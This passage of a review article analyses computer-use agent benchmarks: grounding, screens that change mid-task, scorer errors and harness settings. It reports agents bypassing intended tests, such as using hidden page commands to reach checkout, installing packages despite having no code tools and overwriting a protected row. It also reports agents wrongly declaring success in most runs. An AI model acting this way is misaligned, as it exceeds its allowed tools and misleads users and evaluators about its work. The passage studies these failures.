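Missed checkpoints cluster in particular tasks, as missed subgoals do in OSWorld-Pro. One mistake can make an agent miss several checkpoints, for example if it overlooks a receipt and leaves out both the expense and its attachment. But because the scorer checks only the final state, an agent can get the beginning of a task wrong and still earn credit for later parts.

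A higher partial score doesn't always mean more finished tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran with maximum instead of medium reasoning, its partial score rose from 33.9% to 41.5%, but it finished 9 tasks instead of 10.

### What stops the agents

XLANG Lab tagged the tasks with ten kinds of difficulty, such as combining several sources or following a tutorial. A low score on a tagged task doesn't prove that this difficulty caused the failure, since the agent may have gone wrong earlier. The lab therefore examined runs by Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3 and gave each difficulty in each run one of three labels:

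- **Handled:** the agent reached the difficulty and dealt with it. GPT-5.5 compared a schedule in email attachments with a calendar, added the required events and removed only the personal ones that clashed.
- **Blocked:** the agent reached the difficulty and failed because of it. MiniMax M3 identified a set of job applicants but delivered only one of the expected CVs.
- **Untested:** the agent never reached the difficulty, failed for another reason or found a way around it. GPT-5.5 passed a browser game by running a script that read the game's pixels, so the run didn't test whether it could react to a moving screen.

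The paper concludes that agents are weakest when they have to recover unstated information, keep track of many items, resolve conflicts between sources or keep up with changes. The employee number in the reimbursement task is an example of unstated information. Yuan's example of conflicting sources is a task where an agent has to buy two adjacent concert seats. The seats look adjacent on the chart, but the page's code shows that they aren't.

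Average scores by category don't show this weakness clearly. Opus 4.7's partial score was 49.1% overall, 50.4% on tasks with unstated information, 52.5% on tasks with many items, and 48.0% on tasks with conflicting sources. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on the labels, which involve judgment about why a run failed.

Forgetting seems to be part of the problem. Yuan said agents often pass a difficult checkpoint and fail an easy one, because by step 300 they have lost a number they read near the start.

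Each model also devoted less than 7% of its activity to detecting and repairing errors. GPT-5.5 labelled the runs, and people checked its labels. According to these labels, Opus 4.7 stopped too early or wrongly declared success in 80% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 itself did so in 83%. In many cases, then, the agents left errors in place because they didn't check the result well enough to find them.

### Is clicking still an obstacle?

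The paper says that agents fail for these reasons "rather than stumbling on basic GUI control or coding". Its own run labels give partial support to this claim:

| Model | Runs with a visual-grounding problem | Runs that relied mainly on code or files | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 71% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 14% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 17% | 8.3% |
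| MiniMax M3 | 61% | 13% | 4.6% |

Visual-grounding problems here include misreading the screen as well as missing a target, and the agent may have recovered from them. Even so, Opus 4.7 had them in 46% of its runs, which is too many to treat grounding as solved for that model. GPT-5.5 had less than half as many but finished no more tasks, which suggests that removing these problems wouldn't be enough.

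GPT-5.5 may have had fewer grounding problems because it used the mouse less. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that agents mostly avoid the interface and that their clicking doesn't generalise to real graphical work. GPT-5.5's low rate of grounding problems is weak evidence against this view, because it is a poor measure of how well the model would click if it had to.

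A second check uses the 45 tasks that XLANG Lab tagged as needing visual-spatial precision, such as exact placement, alignment or geometry. Each model's results on the other 63 tasks can be calculated from its overall score.

| Model | Partial score, visual-spatial tasks | Partial score, other tasks | Finished, visual-spatial tasks | Finished, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.9% | 53% | 6 of 45 | 9 of 63 |
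| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.5% | 45% | 4 of 45 | 5 of 63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.2% | 48% | 5 of 45 | 9 of 63 |
| MiniMax M3 | 19.8% | 24% | 2 of 45 | 3 of 63 |

The two Claude models earn about nine points less partial credit on the visual-spatial tasks than on the others, so poor visual precision does lower their scores. But all four models finish about the same share of tasks in each group. If poor visual precision were the main reason for failure, they should finish noticeably more of the other tasks. The counts are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

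Many visual-spatial failures also have little to do with clicking. One agent rebuilt a bracket from an engineering drawing by writing a Python script and scored 0.35 because the main cylinder and some slots had the wrong dimensions. Another was asked to black out every spider in a video but put one box on the wrong side of the frame. In a third case, which did involve the mouse, GPT-5.5 repeatedly tried to drag puzzle pieces and never completed the level. The paper's claim is reasonable for ordinary buttons and menus, but agents still have trouble understanding drawings and moving images, which tests such as ScreenSpot-Pro barely cover.

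### Scores since the launch

Newer models finish about twice as many tasks as Opus 4.8 did. Claude Fable 5, which scores above 85% on both ScreenSpot-Pro and OSWorld-Verified, completes only 36.1% of OSWorld 2.0. That figure comes from Anthropic's launch table for Fable 5.1, the model's successor, which the website Tabbit reproduces.

The table lists the main systems with both scores. The last column uses the same calculation as for Opus 4.8 above.

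| System | Source of the scores | Binary completion | Partial score | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI's leaderboard | 44.3% | 77.7% | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% | 62% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Snorkel AI's leaderboard | 39.3% | 69.6% | 50% |
| Sai | Simular | 28.3% | 73.0% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI's leaderboard | 27.3% | 62.7% | 49% |
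| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |

Sai's 73% is a partial score, as Steel.dev notes, and Sai fully completed 28.3% of tasks. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, instead calls the 73% a "success rate" and takes it to mean that the agent could handle roughly three-quarters of tasks without human help. Simular, whose staff include a contributor to the benchmark, ran the test itself with its own agent software.

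The 62.57% that Cross gives for GPT-5.6 Sol is also a partial score. It comes from OpenAI's own test of Sol as a single agent, and OpenAI didn't publish a binary figure. Snorkel AI ran the same model at maximum effort, with batched actions and a limit of 500 steps, and got nearly the same partial score. Sai's partial score is about ten points higher than Sol's, but Sai finishes only about one more task, so almost all of its lead comes from getting further on tasks it doesn't finish.

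Some developers publish only the partial score, which is more flattering than the binary one. Steel.dev lists partial scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon, both on a subset of tasks that run offline, but no binary scores for either. Steel.dev ranks systems by partial score because it separates them better, while Epoch AI charts binary completion.

Small differences between these systems' scores mean little. XLANG Lab says scores are comparable only within one release of the benchmark, and the August 2026 release changed tasks and grading. Anthropic also modified some tasks and the grading for its Fable 5.1 run, and Anthropic's safety restrictions caused the model to score zero on certain tasks. Snorkel AI's leaderboard has two entries for Opus 5 at maximum effort with batched actions, with binary completion of 44.3% and 31.4%. That gap is about 14 tasks, far more than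 the gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 in the table.

### Keeping the model and changing how it tracks the task

If agents fail because they lose track of a task, better record-keeping should help even when the model stays the same. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LongHorizon-Harness* by dividing the work among three roles, all played by the same model.

A manager keeps a written record of the task's requirements, the files produced so far and the facts discovered. It can't see or operate the computer. It passes one subtask at a time to an executor, which does the work in a fresh context. An auditor then inspects the computer without changing anything and reports what is complete. The manager marks an item done only if the auditor confirmed it, then chooses the next subtask. In the reimbursement task, the record could hold the account codes from step 9 until the agent needed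 them, and an audit might catch the missing images before submission.

On OSWorld 2.0, this harness raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's binary completion from 2.8% to 8.3%, or from 3 tasks to 9, and its partial score from 21.5% to 35.2%. The 8.3% completion rate matches Claude Sonnet 4.6's in the original study. On a subset of about a third of the tasks, Opus 4.7 went from 7 finished tasks to 12, and its partial score rose from 55.8% to 66.9%. The gains in finished tasks are small enough that chance could explain much of them, but the partial scores rose for both models.

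The OSWorld 2.0 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of record-keeping, however. The new harness also let the agents use command-line tools, while the baseline runs used the standard computer-use interface with one action per step. Qwen also produced 3.6 times as many output tokens, so it had more opportunity to retry.

Ma and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that mix graphical and command-line work. Using Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, Qwen 3.7-Plus passed 51.8% of the tasks without the added roles and 80.7% with them. Extra computation may account for some of this gain, since the full harness used 2.3 times as many tokens. But on 17 game-related tasks from the same benchmark, Opus 4.7's average score rose from 0.68 to 0.81 with the full harness, while it used a third fewer tokens.

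One WeaveBench example shows how a separate record can help. Qwen had to collect evidence from a network-analysis program, but a dialog stopped responding. With Claude Code alone, Qwen detected the problem but kept returning to the same dialog for more than 400 steps, and scored 0.59. With the new harness, the manager recorded which evidence was still missing and later executors collected it, raising the score to 0.92.

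## Screens that change while the agent is working

A stored screenshot stays the same however long a model takes to answer, but running software can change the screen between when the agent captures it and when it acts. A pop-up may appear, or a page may finish loading and push a button down. The agent then needs a newer screenshot or a faster response.

The task itself can also change. While an agent is exporting the March budget, Dana may write that she needs the April figures instead. Every click can still be accurate, but the result is wrong unless the agent reads the message and changes its plan.

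Other important facts may hardly show on the screen. A file may have unsaved changes, or the mail program may have the keyboard focus while the spreadsheet fills most of the display, so the agent types into the wrong window. A newer screenshot may not help, because the agent often has to take an action, such as reopening the file, to check.

### A correct click that lands in the wrong place

Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, built five small tasks in which the screen changes while the model is deciding. In one, the agent has to press the Continue button on a form. The harness takes a screenshot, and the model starts working out where to click. Two seconds after the page appears, a banner opens above the button and pushes it down. The model gives the button's position in the screenshot, so the click lands on the banner.

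With Qwen3.8-27B, the original click failed in all 100 trials. A click test based on the first screenshot would have marked those clicks correct. When the harness moved each click to the button's latest position just before sending it, all 100 trials succeeded.

The table shows successes out of 100 for this task and two others. Starting again means running the model a second time on a newer screenshot.

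| What changes while the model is deciding | Original action kept | Model starts again | Position or text updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A balloon jumps 96 pixels once | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| A login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| A banner pushes a button down | 0 | not reported | 100 |

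Looking again works if the screen changes once and then stays still, but not for the drifting balloon, because a second run of the model more than doubles the response time and the balloon keeps moving. When the balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second, the second run turns a successful click into a miss.

Updating the position takes about a millisecond, but Chen and Wang wrote the update rules separately for each task. Their perfect scores therefore show how much an outdated position hurts performance, but not what a general-purpose agent could achieve. Updating the position also can't help when the right action changes, as in their trading task, where a buy signal turns into a sell signal.

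An agent can also act too late. One Qwen3.8-27B agent took 5.3 seconds to click a notification that disappeared after 4. The agent succeeded in every trial when the interface paused until it acted, and in none when the interface kept running.

Live benchmarks only partly test how agents handle a screen that changes while they work. OSWorld, WebArena and AndroidWorld keep running while the agent thinks, but as Chen and Wang point out, none of them makes success depend on when the agent acts. If nothing on the screen changes in the meantime, an agent that takes a minute per click can score as well as one that takes a second.

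### How long agents take to act

Finding the target accounts for little of the delay. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) timed Agent S2 on 37 OSWorld tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the planner and a separate 7B model for grounding. Planning and reviewing earlier actions took 75–94% of the time, depending on the application, while grounding took 3–6%. A click test that recorded response times would therefore greatly underestimate how outdated a screenshot is by the time the agent acts on it.

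The delay also grows during a task. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones, because the harness sent the model the full history each time. The grounder received only the current screenshot, so its response time stayed short. In one 50-step task, the agent worked for more than 40 minutes. Harnesses that shorten the history should slow down less.

Giving the agent a list of the elements on the screen can make targets easier to identify, but it sometimes added to the delay. Abhyankar and colleagues found that generating this list took 3 to 26 seconds.

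Newer models still take several seconds to act after a screenshot. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.5 seconds between screenshot and action on ten OSWorld tasks, with a range of 3.2 to 13.2 seconds. If notifications arrived at random about once a minute, one would appear during a 6.5-second gap on about 10% of steps, or about 28% if the gap tripled. Most notifications would do no harm, but an agent that takes hundreds of steps would encounter many of them.

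The harness can also take the next screenshot before a page has finished loading. To avoid this, most harnesses wait a fixed time after each action. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this wait ranges from 0 to 10 seconds in OSWorld's official agent scripts. *cua-speedrun* (2026) found that a fixed two-second wait caused most of the delay that OSWorld's own software added to each step. A long wait gives pages time to load, but a brief message may disappear before the agent sees it.

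Su and colleagues replaced the fixed wait with a small model that continuously monitors the screen. It signals the harness when the screen is ready, interrupts the agent's reasoning if something important changes, and cancels actions whose target has disappeared. On 100 OSWorld-Verified tasks, this cut time spent outside reasoning by a third, but success rose only slightly, from 66.3% to 68.0%. On 49 web tasks designed to change during the run, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2%. That gain is only about two tasks, so it is weak evidence that monitoring helps agents complete more tasks. The OSWorld result suggests that outdated screenshots cause few failures on that benchmark, probably because its screens seldom change by themselves.

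### Desktop-Delta Bench: working out what changed

An agent that receives a new screenshot has to work out what changed and whether its last click or something unrelated caused it. *Desktop-Delta Bench* tests this skill with 2,013 items from recordings of people doing office work on Ubuntu. In 1,550 of them, the model has to reconstruct an action from screenshots taken before and after it. In the other 463, the model has to put three screenshots in chronological order.

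The three screenshots may be seconds or minutes apart, so the model has to recognise progress, such as a document going from empty to edited to saved. In 105 of the ordering items, one screenshot is a decoy from a different recording. This mimics a common problem in office work, where an old window, a similar file or an earlier version of a document can get into the agent's history. An agent that mistakes one of these for the current document may conclude that it has already made an edit, or may copy the wrong figures.

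Pillai and colleagues didn't tell the models whether an item contained a decoy, so there were 12 possible answers, and random guessing would get 8.3% right. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored highest both on items without a decoy (65.1%) and on items with one (65.7%). The table shows results for six models that also received the task instruction. The last column, which Pillai and colleagues don't report, is the fourth column divided by the third.

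| Model | No decoy: all three in order | Decoy identified | Decoy identified and the other two in order | Order correct once the decoy was identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.0% | 96.2% | 64.8% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.5% | 92.4% | 54.3% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.7% | 97.1% | 51.4% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41.1% | 54.3% | 33.3% | 61% |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.9% | 87.6% | 46.7% | 53% |
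| Kimi K2.6 | 31.6% | 27.6% | 15.2% | 55% |

Opus 4.8 almost always identified the screenshot that didn't belong. It then had only two screenshots left to order, and it ordered them correctly 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Recognising a screenshot from another task is evidently much easier than telling which of two related screenshots came first.

MiniMax M3 also tended to repeat the order in which it received the screenshots. This accounted for more than 40% of its wrong answers, although the items were shuffled so that no order was more likely than another.

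These scores don't directly predict failures on live tasks. A working agent knows when it took each screenshot and which action it just sent, so it never has to order screenshots without that information. Gemini 3.6 Flash orders screenshots far better than Sonnet 5, but the two complete similar shares of OSWorld tasks (83% and 81.2%). The ability to order screenshots probably matters more when something other than the agent changes the screen.

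Some of the recordings involve such changes, including a late cancellation, a corrected recipient and a word processor that freezes. When the eight models were not given the task instruction, they all scored lowest on the 88 ordering items from these recordings. The best, Gemini 3.6 Flash, got 47.7% of them right, compared with 63.8% of all ordering items.

In the action items, models recognised drags less reliably than clicks (the best F1 scores were 0.76 for drags and 0.96 for clicks). Pillai and colleagues found that models usually located the drags they recognised, but this finding depends on the model and on a generous standard. The location score averages accuracy over error margins from zero to 20% of the screen's diagonal, or about 440 pixels on a 1920 × 1080 display. An action that the model didn't recognise counts as a miss at every margin.

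By this measure, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.86 on clicks and 0.54 on drags. No model recognised more than 63.4% of the drags, so Gemini must have averaged at least 84% on those it recognised. Opus 4.8 scored only 0.32 on drags. Given its F1 score, it can have averaged at most 57% on the drags it recognised, so it often misjudged where they started or ended.

Keyboard commands were harder still. The best model identified the exact keys only 46.4% of the time, whereas the best score for typed text was 84.4%. Typed text appears on the screen, but a shortcut often changes little that is visible. Copying a cell, for example, mainly changes the clipboard.

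Even this benchmark can't fully test changes that leave no visible trace, because a fair question needs an answer that the screenshots support. Human reviewers removed 43% of the candidate action items, including those where the two screenshots didn't clearly point to a single action. An agent working on a task can't skip such cases, so if it can't tell whether a file has been saved, it has to check.

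### Moving screens and changing instructions in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* classifies six of its 108 long tasks as having streaming interaction, meaning the screen changes between the agent's observation and its action. Ten have a dynamic environment, where new messages change the requirements during the run. In the reimbursement task, for example, an email can arrive that changes the claim.

One streaming task asks the agent to select a suite on a hotel-booking site. A promotional pop-up with a countdown keeps moving across the results page, and the agent has to close the pop-up before choosing the hotel. *OSWorld 2.0* shows a run in which the agent finds the close button in each screenshot, but the pop-up has moved by the time the click arrives.

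In one of the dynamic tasks, an accountant's agent fills in purchase orders under rules that a manager posts in a chat. While it works, new messages allow an exception for a camera, raise the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and change the approved supplier. Two models made errors that more accurate clicking would not have prevented. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the form intact but missed a delayed approval. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row.

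| Model | Dynamic tasks: partial score | Dynamic tasks finished | Streaming tasks: partial score | Streaming tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.2% | 3 of 10 | 57.8% | 3 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.1% | 3 of 10 | 36.1% | 2 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 1 of 10 | 4.7% | 0 of 6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 17.9% | 0 of 10 | 6.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 16.3% | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0 of 6 |

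GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished a larger share of these tasks than of the whole benchmark (about 13–14%), but the samples are too small to show that they cope well with change. Finishing 3 of 10 tasks is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and finishing 3 of 6 is compatible with one from 12% to 88%.

Some runs also succeeded by avoiding the difficulty. Besides passing the browser game with a script, GPT-5.5 completed the hotel task by searching the website's code for hidden commands and using them to open the checkout page. It got full marks without showing that it could click a moving target. Opus 4.7 did get past the pop-up in its run, so the pop-up doesn't always stop an agent that works from screenshots.

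### Pop-ups, resolution changes and competing windows

*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of tests, which added nine kinds of everyday disturbance to OSWorld's 369 tasks. Because the tasks stay the same, the results show how much each disturbance lowers performance. The table covers three of the disturbances and five of the nine models.

| Model | No disturbance | Pop-ups | Resolution change | Competing windows |
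|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.2% | 10.3% | 11.7% | 19.3% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 22.4% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 18.9% |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 16.2% | 13.1% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.0% | 1.9% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 5.2% | 7.0% | 2.8% |

UI-TARS-1.5-7B lost more than half of its successes, about 51 tasks, when pop-ups appeared, and nearly as many when the resolution changed. It lost about 18 with competing windows, a drop that could be chance if we consider this model alone. But all nine models did worse with each of these three disturbances, so it is fairly certain that all three reduce success.

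These are old models with low scores even on undisturbed tasks, and stronger agents may lose a smaller share of their successes. The short step limit probably made the losses larger too, because closing a pop-up leaves the agent one fewer step for the task.

Sun and colleagues looked at individual runs of UI-TARS-1.5-7B to see what went wrong. The agent clicked on pop-ups even when these didn't cover its target, missed targets after the resolution changed, and worked in the wrong window when several were open. When an outside event closed or minimised a window, it sometimes treated the change as a result of its own last action.

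A click test could include some of these conditions, such as screenshots with pop-ups or at unusual resolutions. But it couldn't show whether the agent returns to its task after closing the pop-up, or whether it notices that someone else moved the window.

Sun and colleagues then trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on disturbed screens and used the trained model to describe what had changed after each step. The success rate with pop-ups rose from 10.3% to 21.5%, although the training tasks came from the same benchmark, which may have inflated the gain. With a changed resolution, the success rate rose only from 11.7% to 12.5%.

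## Errors in the whole-task scores themselves

Comparing click accuracy with task success makes sense only if the task score is roughly right and the tasks require clicking. Neither is always true of OSWorld. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the benchmark in 2025. One reviewer categorised all 361 tasks that don't need Google Drive, and a second checked a random sample.

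| Kind of task | Approximate share of OSWorld |
|---|---|
| Needs more than 20 actions | 12% |
| Needs more than 50 actions | 5% |
| Needs only a terminal | 15% |
| Allows scripts to replace much of the clicking | another 30% |
| Depends on live data from the internet | 10% |
| Impossible by design | 8% |
| Contains a serious error | 10% |

Most tasks need fewer than ten actions, and the median is six, so errors have few steps in which to build up. A typical task is to fill the background layer of an open picture with green. An agent that could never recover from a mistake would need only 97.5% accuracy per step to finish 86% of six-step tasks.

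The benchmark also changes over time. The July 2025 repairs affected most instructions and scoring functions, and XLANG Lab had changed about another 10% of the instructions by the time of the review. A newer agent's higher score may therefore partly reflect easier or clearer tasks. Changes to websites can also affect scores. In one task, the agent has to find a cheap hotel on TripAdvisor, and the scorer looks for elements at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible to pass.

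### Finishing tasks without clicking

One OSWorld task asks the agent to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but an agent can write a short Python script that edits the file. OSWorld checks only the final state, so the script earns full credit. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install packages for editing spreadsheets even though its harness gave it no code tools.

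Two agents can therefore get the same score with very different clicking ability. If one agent finishes 95% of the tasks that need little clicking (45% of the total) and 50% of the rest, it scores about 70%, the same as an agent that finishes 70% of each group.

OSWorld's leaderboard has a separate category for agents that use only the mouse and keyboard. Andreux and colleagues entered Surfer 2 in this category, where it scored 60.1%. Agent S3, which can also call a coding agent, had the best score in the unrestricted category at the time, 69.9%.

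An agent restricted to mouse and keyboard can still open a terminal and type commands. When given an OSWorld task to switch Chrome's interface to Korean, Surfer 2 relaunched Chrome in Korean from the terminal. OSWorld counts this task as impossible because Chrome has no visible language selector. Andreux and colleagues left the result out of Surfer 2's success rate.

Agents also differ in how much they use code on longer tasks. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces or files, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these and another 37% on the graphical interface. Across both models' runs, the agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks. Click accuracy should therefore predict GPT-5.5's task success less well than Opus 4.7's.

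### Instructions with more than one meaning

Epoch AI found that working out what an instruction meant was often the hardest part of a task. In one task, the agent must align "the first textbox" on three slides to the right, centre and left. The instruction could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on two of the slides the box belongs to a group. One of the two reviewers thought the task was hopelessly ambiguous, while the other guessed the intended meaning.

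Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, measured how much this matters. They rewrote OSWorld's instructions to state what the scoring script required, while trying not to give away the solution. Each agent attempted every task three times.

| Agent | Average success, original wording | Average success, clearer wording | All three attempts succeed, original | All three attempts succeed, clearer |
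|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 35.7% | 38.2% |

GPT-5 gained 10.5 points without any change to its grounding, while o3 gained 4.4 points when the much more accurate GTA1-32B replaced Jedi-7B.

The rewritten instructions may also have revealed requirements that nobody could have guessed. In a car-rental task that Epoch AI describes, the user asks for a car "from the 10th to the 11th", but the scorer also requires the pickup and return times to be noon. The gains therefore reflect both vague requests and overly strict scoring.

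### Failures that weren't failures

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked 150 runs marked as failures to see how often the verdict was wrong. Their audit covered OSWorld, WebArena, VisualWebArena (web tasks that depend on images), WorkArena (administrative work in the business software ServiceNow) and AssistantBench (questions that require searching the open web).

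| Benchmark | Runs | Correct result rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Genuine failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 47 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 23 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 16 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 122 |

In total, 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. Scorers rejected a correct result in 10.7% of runs, and the task itself was broken in 4.7%. In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations but was still marked as failing. One OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information. On AssistantBench, search errors and anti-bot tests blocked some agents.

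The 95% confidence interval for the overall rate of wrong verdicts is about 10% to 22%, and the samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. The rate also depends on who judges the runs. Two language models labelled every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. On those 104 runs, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% according to one model to 20.2% according to one human group.

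When a scorer rejects correct results, these errors make up a larger share of a strong agent's recorded failures than of a weak agent's. Suppose a scorer rejects 5% of correct results and never passes a wrong one. An agent that truly succeeds half the time would score 47.5%, and about 5% of its recorded failures would actually be successes. If the agent truly succeeded 90% of the time, it would score 85.5%, and that share would rise to 31%. For agents that now score around 86% on OSWorld, scoring errors could therefore account for a large part of the remaining failures.

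### Successes that weren't successes

Dong and colleagues sampled only runs that the benchmarks had marked as failures, so their audit can't show how common false passes are or whether scores are too low overall. If an agent had a recorded score of 70% and 10.7% of its failures were really successes, correcting them would raise its score by 3.2 points. But if 5% of its passes were also really failures, correcting those would lower its score by 3.5 points, leaving it slightly below 70%.

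Some scorers pass agents that did the task wrong. One OSWorld task asks the agent to zoom out "a little bit" from a spreadsheet shown at 260%. Epoch AI found that the scorer checks only whether the zoom level went down, so an agent would pass even if it shrank the sheet to an unreadable 10%. WebArena scores 176 tasks by checking whether the answer includes a required phrase, which lets some wrong answers pass. Andreux and colleagues replaced these text checks with a vote by five language-model judges. They also corrected 71 tasks, which raised Surfer 2's score from 67.4% to 69.6%.

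A final-state check can also miss harm the agent does during the task. *OSWorld 2.0* describes an agent that could upload a software project while exposing a secret access key stored in one of the project's files. XLANG Lab runs separate safety checks for such side effects on some tasks. Shi, Sharma and colleagues point out that developers also use task scorers to reward models during training, so scoring errors can make the models worse.

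Scoring errors may distort agents' rankings less than their scores. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking of 19 agents (rank correlation 0.958). If computer-use benchmarks behave similarly, comparing two agents on the same version of a benchmark is safer than reading either score as the share of work the agent can do.

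### Why the genuine failures happened

Dong and colleagues assigned each of the 122 genuine failures to the earliest error that made the run fail.

| Error | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Planning** | **43** | **35.2%** |
| Repeating a plan that isn't working | 20 | 16.4% |
| Violating the instruction | 18 | 14.8% |
| Relying on a feature that doesn't exist | 5 | 4.1% |
| **Execution** | **17** | **13.9%** |
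| Choosing the wrong position or control | 9 | 7.4% |
| Using a tool wrongly, or lacking a needed action | 6 | 4.9% |
| Losing earlier information | 2 | 1.6% |
| **Checking results** | **48** | **39.3%** |
| Repeating an action that has no effect | 36 | 29.5% |
| Stopping too early | 8 | 6.6% |
| Checking wrongly or not at all | 4 | 3.3% |
| **Other or unclear** | **14** | **11.5%** |

Grounding errors account for 9 of the 122 failures (about 7%), compared with 75% in the original OSWorld study. That study examined older agents and counted every run with an inaccurate click, whereas Dong and colleagues assigned each run a single cause.

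That choice may hide some missed clicks. If an agent with a sound plan keeps clicking beside a button, the run can count as repeating an action that has no effect. Even if all 36 runs in that category began with a misplaced click, grounding would have contributed to 45 failures, or 37%. The true share is probably lower. In one of the 36 runs, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results", so better aim probably wouldn't have helped.

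The causes are also less certain than the verdicts. The two language models agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa of 0.41, compared with 0.71 for the verdicts (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

### When people judge agents on their own tasks

A benchmark's tasks may not represent what people want done, even if the scoring is perfect. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let users write their own tasks. Two anonymous agents then attempted each task on identical virtual computers, and the user watched the recordings, chose the better agent and marked whether each result was correct. The study collected 2,201 usable votes from 1,058 people on 12 agents. The table ranks the top eight by Elo score, which is based on wins and losses, as in chess.

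| Agent | Elo score | Marked correct | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 52.0% | 416 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 52.3% | 507 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 49.9% | 533 |
| Operator | 1064 | 37.4% | 511 |
| CoAct-1 | 1043 | 41.8% | 110 |
| OpenCUA | 1023 | 38.5% | 109 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1023 | 35.8% | 425 |
| GPT-5 | 1002 | 34.3% | 108 |

CoAct-1, which combines clicking with code, had reported a leading score of 60.1% on OSWorld-Verified but came fifth here. It did well on technical tasks but often chose the wrong tool for everyday ones. Its 41.8% result is based on only 110 votes, which gives a margin of error of about nine points either way, so its exact rank is uncertain.

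UI-TARS-1.5 also dropped in the Arena. Among five agents with scores on both tests, it ranked second on OSWorld, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but fell behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the Arena. Claude Sonnet 4 came first on both tests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came last on both, so OSWorld still separated the best of these agents from the weakest.

The mix of tasks probably explains some of the changes. A language model classified only 20.7% of 1,000 user tasks as similar to OSWorld's, and UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the similar ones.

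Users also cared about more than correct results. Operator ranked above CoAct-1 even though users marked fewer of Operator's results correct. Users sometimes preferred an agent that failed but made useful progress or tried to fix its mistakes. Agents that asked one or two questions won most often. Users could also miss errors, because CoAct-1's code sometimes caused ones that the screen recording didn't show.

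### The harness, the step limit and repeated attempts

Harness settings other than the step limit also affect task scores. Surfer 2's harness makes the agent take at least 15 steps on OSWorld so that it doesn't stop too early, although the median task needs only six actions. After 100 steps, the harness clears the agent's memory but leaves the computer as it is, so the agent can continue.

Harnesses also differ in whether they allow several actions per step. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task when limited to one action per step, and 597 actions over 161 steps when allowed several. It finished about five more tasks when allowed several, though that difference could be chance, and its partial score stayed at 49%.

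Step limits can affect rankings as well as scores. Wang and colleagues took 100 pairs of Arena runs, which had a 50-step limit, cut each run to its first 15 steps, and had people vote again. The new ranking had a correlation of only 0.71 with the original.

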